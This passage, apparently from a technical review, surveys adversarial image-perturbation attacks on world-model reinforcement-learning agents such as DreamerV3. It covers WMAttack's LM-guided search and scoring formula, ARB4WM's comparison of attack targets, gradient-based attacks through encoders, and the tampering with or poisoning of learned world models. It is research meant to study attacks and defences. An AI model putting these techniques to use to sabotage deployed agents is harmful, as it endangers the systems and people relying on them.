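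1. The program summarises how the agent's latent states, predictions, actions and rewards behave on a new task. It then retrieves attack settings that worked on tasks with similar summaries.
2. It tests these settings, and a language model uses the results to propose better ones. The most promising settings get longer tests.

The search scores each attack as

D + 0.25F − 0.15 log(1 + T) − 0.05V

where D is the loss of reward relative to the normal score, F is the share of steps at which the action changes, T is the running time and V measures variation between episodes.

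They compared it with random search and with a version of Claudini, a method in which a language model improves attacks on other language models. All three searches attacked DreamerV3 by altering its images. The table gives the average relative loss D, which can exceed 1 because some games have negative scores.

| Tasks | Random search | Claudini | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
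| The same games without Private Eye | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 20 control tasks | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

WMAttack found the most harmful attack on 24 of the 26 Atari games and 18 of the 20 control tasks. A loss of 7.1 on Private Eye inflates the Atari average, but even excluding that game, WMAttack did almost twice as much damage as the baselines.

The comparison has some weaknesses. WMAttack ran for about 40% longer than the baselines on Atari and twice as long on the control tasks. In six games, its best attack changed pixels by 22 to 26 out of 255, although the stated maximum was 20. Guo and colleagues also used the same Atari games to choose the best of six language models and to produce the main result. The other five models gave average losses of 0.72 to 0.92, still well above the baselines.

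It is also unclear which part of the method helps. In a separate comparison, the full method caused an average loss of 0.67, a version without either stage caused 0.62, and the second stage alone caused 0.35. On ten control tasks with TD-MPC2, WMAttack caused an average loss of 0.62, but the researchers ran no baselines for that agent. They did not test any defences.

Changing more actions doesn't necessarily do more harm. In Pong, the best attack changed 32% of the actions and turned near-certain wins into near-certain losses. In Reacher Easy, where a robot arm moves to a target, it changed 94% of the actions but reduced the score by only 14%.

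### Where the error does its damage

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks aimed at different parts of four Dreamer-type agents on 20 tasks. All the attacks altered only the images. The table shows in how many of the 80 combinations of agent and task each attack did the most damage.

| What the attacker tries to do | Most damaging in |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's value estimate | 32 |
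| Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Move the choice of action away from normal | 12 |
| Move the latent state away from normal | 4 |
| Make the encoded state conflict with the predicted one | 4 |

The success of attacks on the critic is surprising, because in Schott and colleagues' tests on PPO agents, false observations aimed at the critic did less harm than those aimed at the actor. But Dreamer's actor and critic take the same latent state as input, so an image that lowers the value estimate probably disturbs the actor too. This could also explain how the patch in *TRAP* harms DreamerV3.

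Dreamer's latent state also includes a memory of earlier images, so an error can outlast the false image that caused it. On four control tasks, one of the agents, R2-Dreamer, averaged 44% of the maximum score when an attack on the value estimate altered every frame. It averaged 68% when the attack covered only the first half of each episode and 74% when the attack covered only the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this difference to memory, but a robot's early fall also affects more of the episode. When the attack altered every fourth frame, the agent averaged 89%, so the genuine images in between allowed it to recover.

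JPEG compression and median filtering restored part of the lost score. They helped much less when the attacker accounted for them when designing the perturbation.

### Changed dynamics or changed inputs

These are all observation attacks, since they change neither the real world nor the agent's networks. But a false observation can make a world-model agent plan with the wrong dynamics, which it can't do to an LQR controller. The battery's equation is correct for any charge, so a false reading gives the controller correct predictions from the wrong starting point. A learned model is reliable only for states similar to those in its training data. An altered image can produce a latent state unlike any of them, from which the model wrongly predicts what the agent's actions will do.

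The experiments don't fully separate the effect of a false starting point from that of wrong predictions. Bhosikar and colleagues mainly gave the agent a false starting point, because they imitated the latent states of realistic scenes. The attack in *ARB4WM* that makes the encoded and predicted states conflict comes closer to causing wrong predictions, and it was rarely the most damaging. An independent sensor could reveal either problem, but it would reveal wrong predictions only after the agent has acted on them.

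An attacker could also tamper with the world model itself, as in *When the World Lies* (2026), so that the agent predicts wrongly in situations the attacker has chosen. This is closer to poisoning, and an operator could in principle discover it by comparing the model with a trusted copy. That comparison would not detect the attacks on images.

### What carries over from explicit equations

Li and colleagues' attacker uses gradients through the controller's optimiser to find harmful forecasts. The same approach works on a world model, because the attacker can differentiate a predicted score back through the learned dynamics and the encoder to each pixel. The planner's final choice is harder to differentiate because it stays the same until another plan becomes cheaper, as in the battery example and the factories' schedules. The predicted costs change smoothly, which is one reason to attack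 the scores rather than the choice. Bhosikar and colleagues avoided the planner by computing gradients only through the encoder.

For the battery's fixed plan, the matrix Ψ gives the worst forecast error and its cost directly, but this exact solution doesn't apply when the model is a neural network. The attacker then follows gradients from some starting point and may miss a much worse attack. In *WMAttack*, for example, a better search almost doubled the measured damage to the same agents. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that the search improves if each revision makes effective attacks more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the search finds the worst attack.

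A defender of a world-model agent also can't rely on a simple limit like the battery's, where a false reading of one unit changes the action by 0.618 units. LeWorldModel's training pushes its latent states toward a normal distribution overall, but this doesn't limit how far a small change to one image can move that image's latent state.
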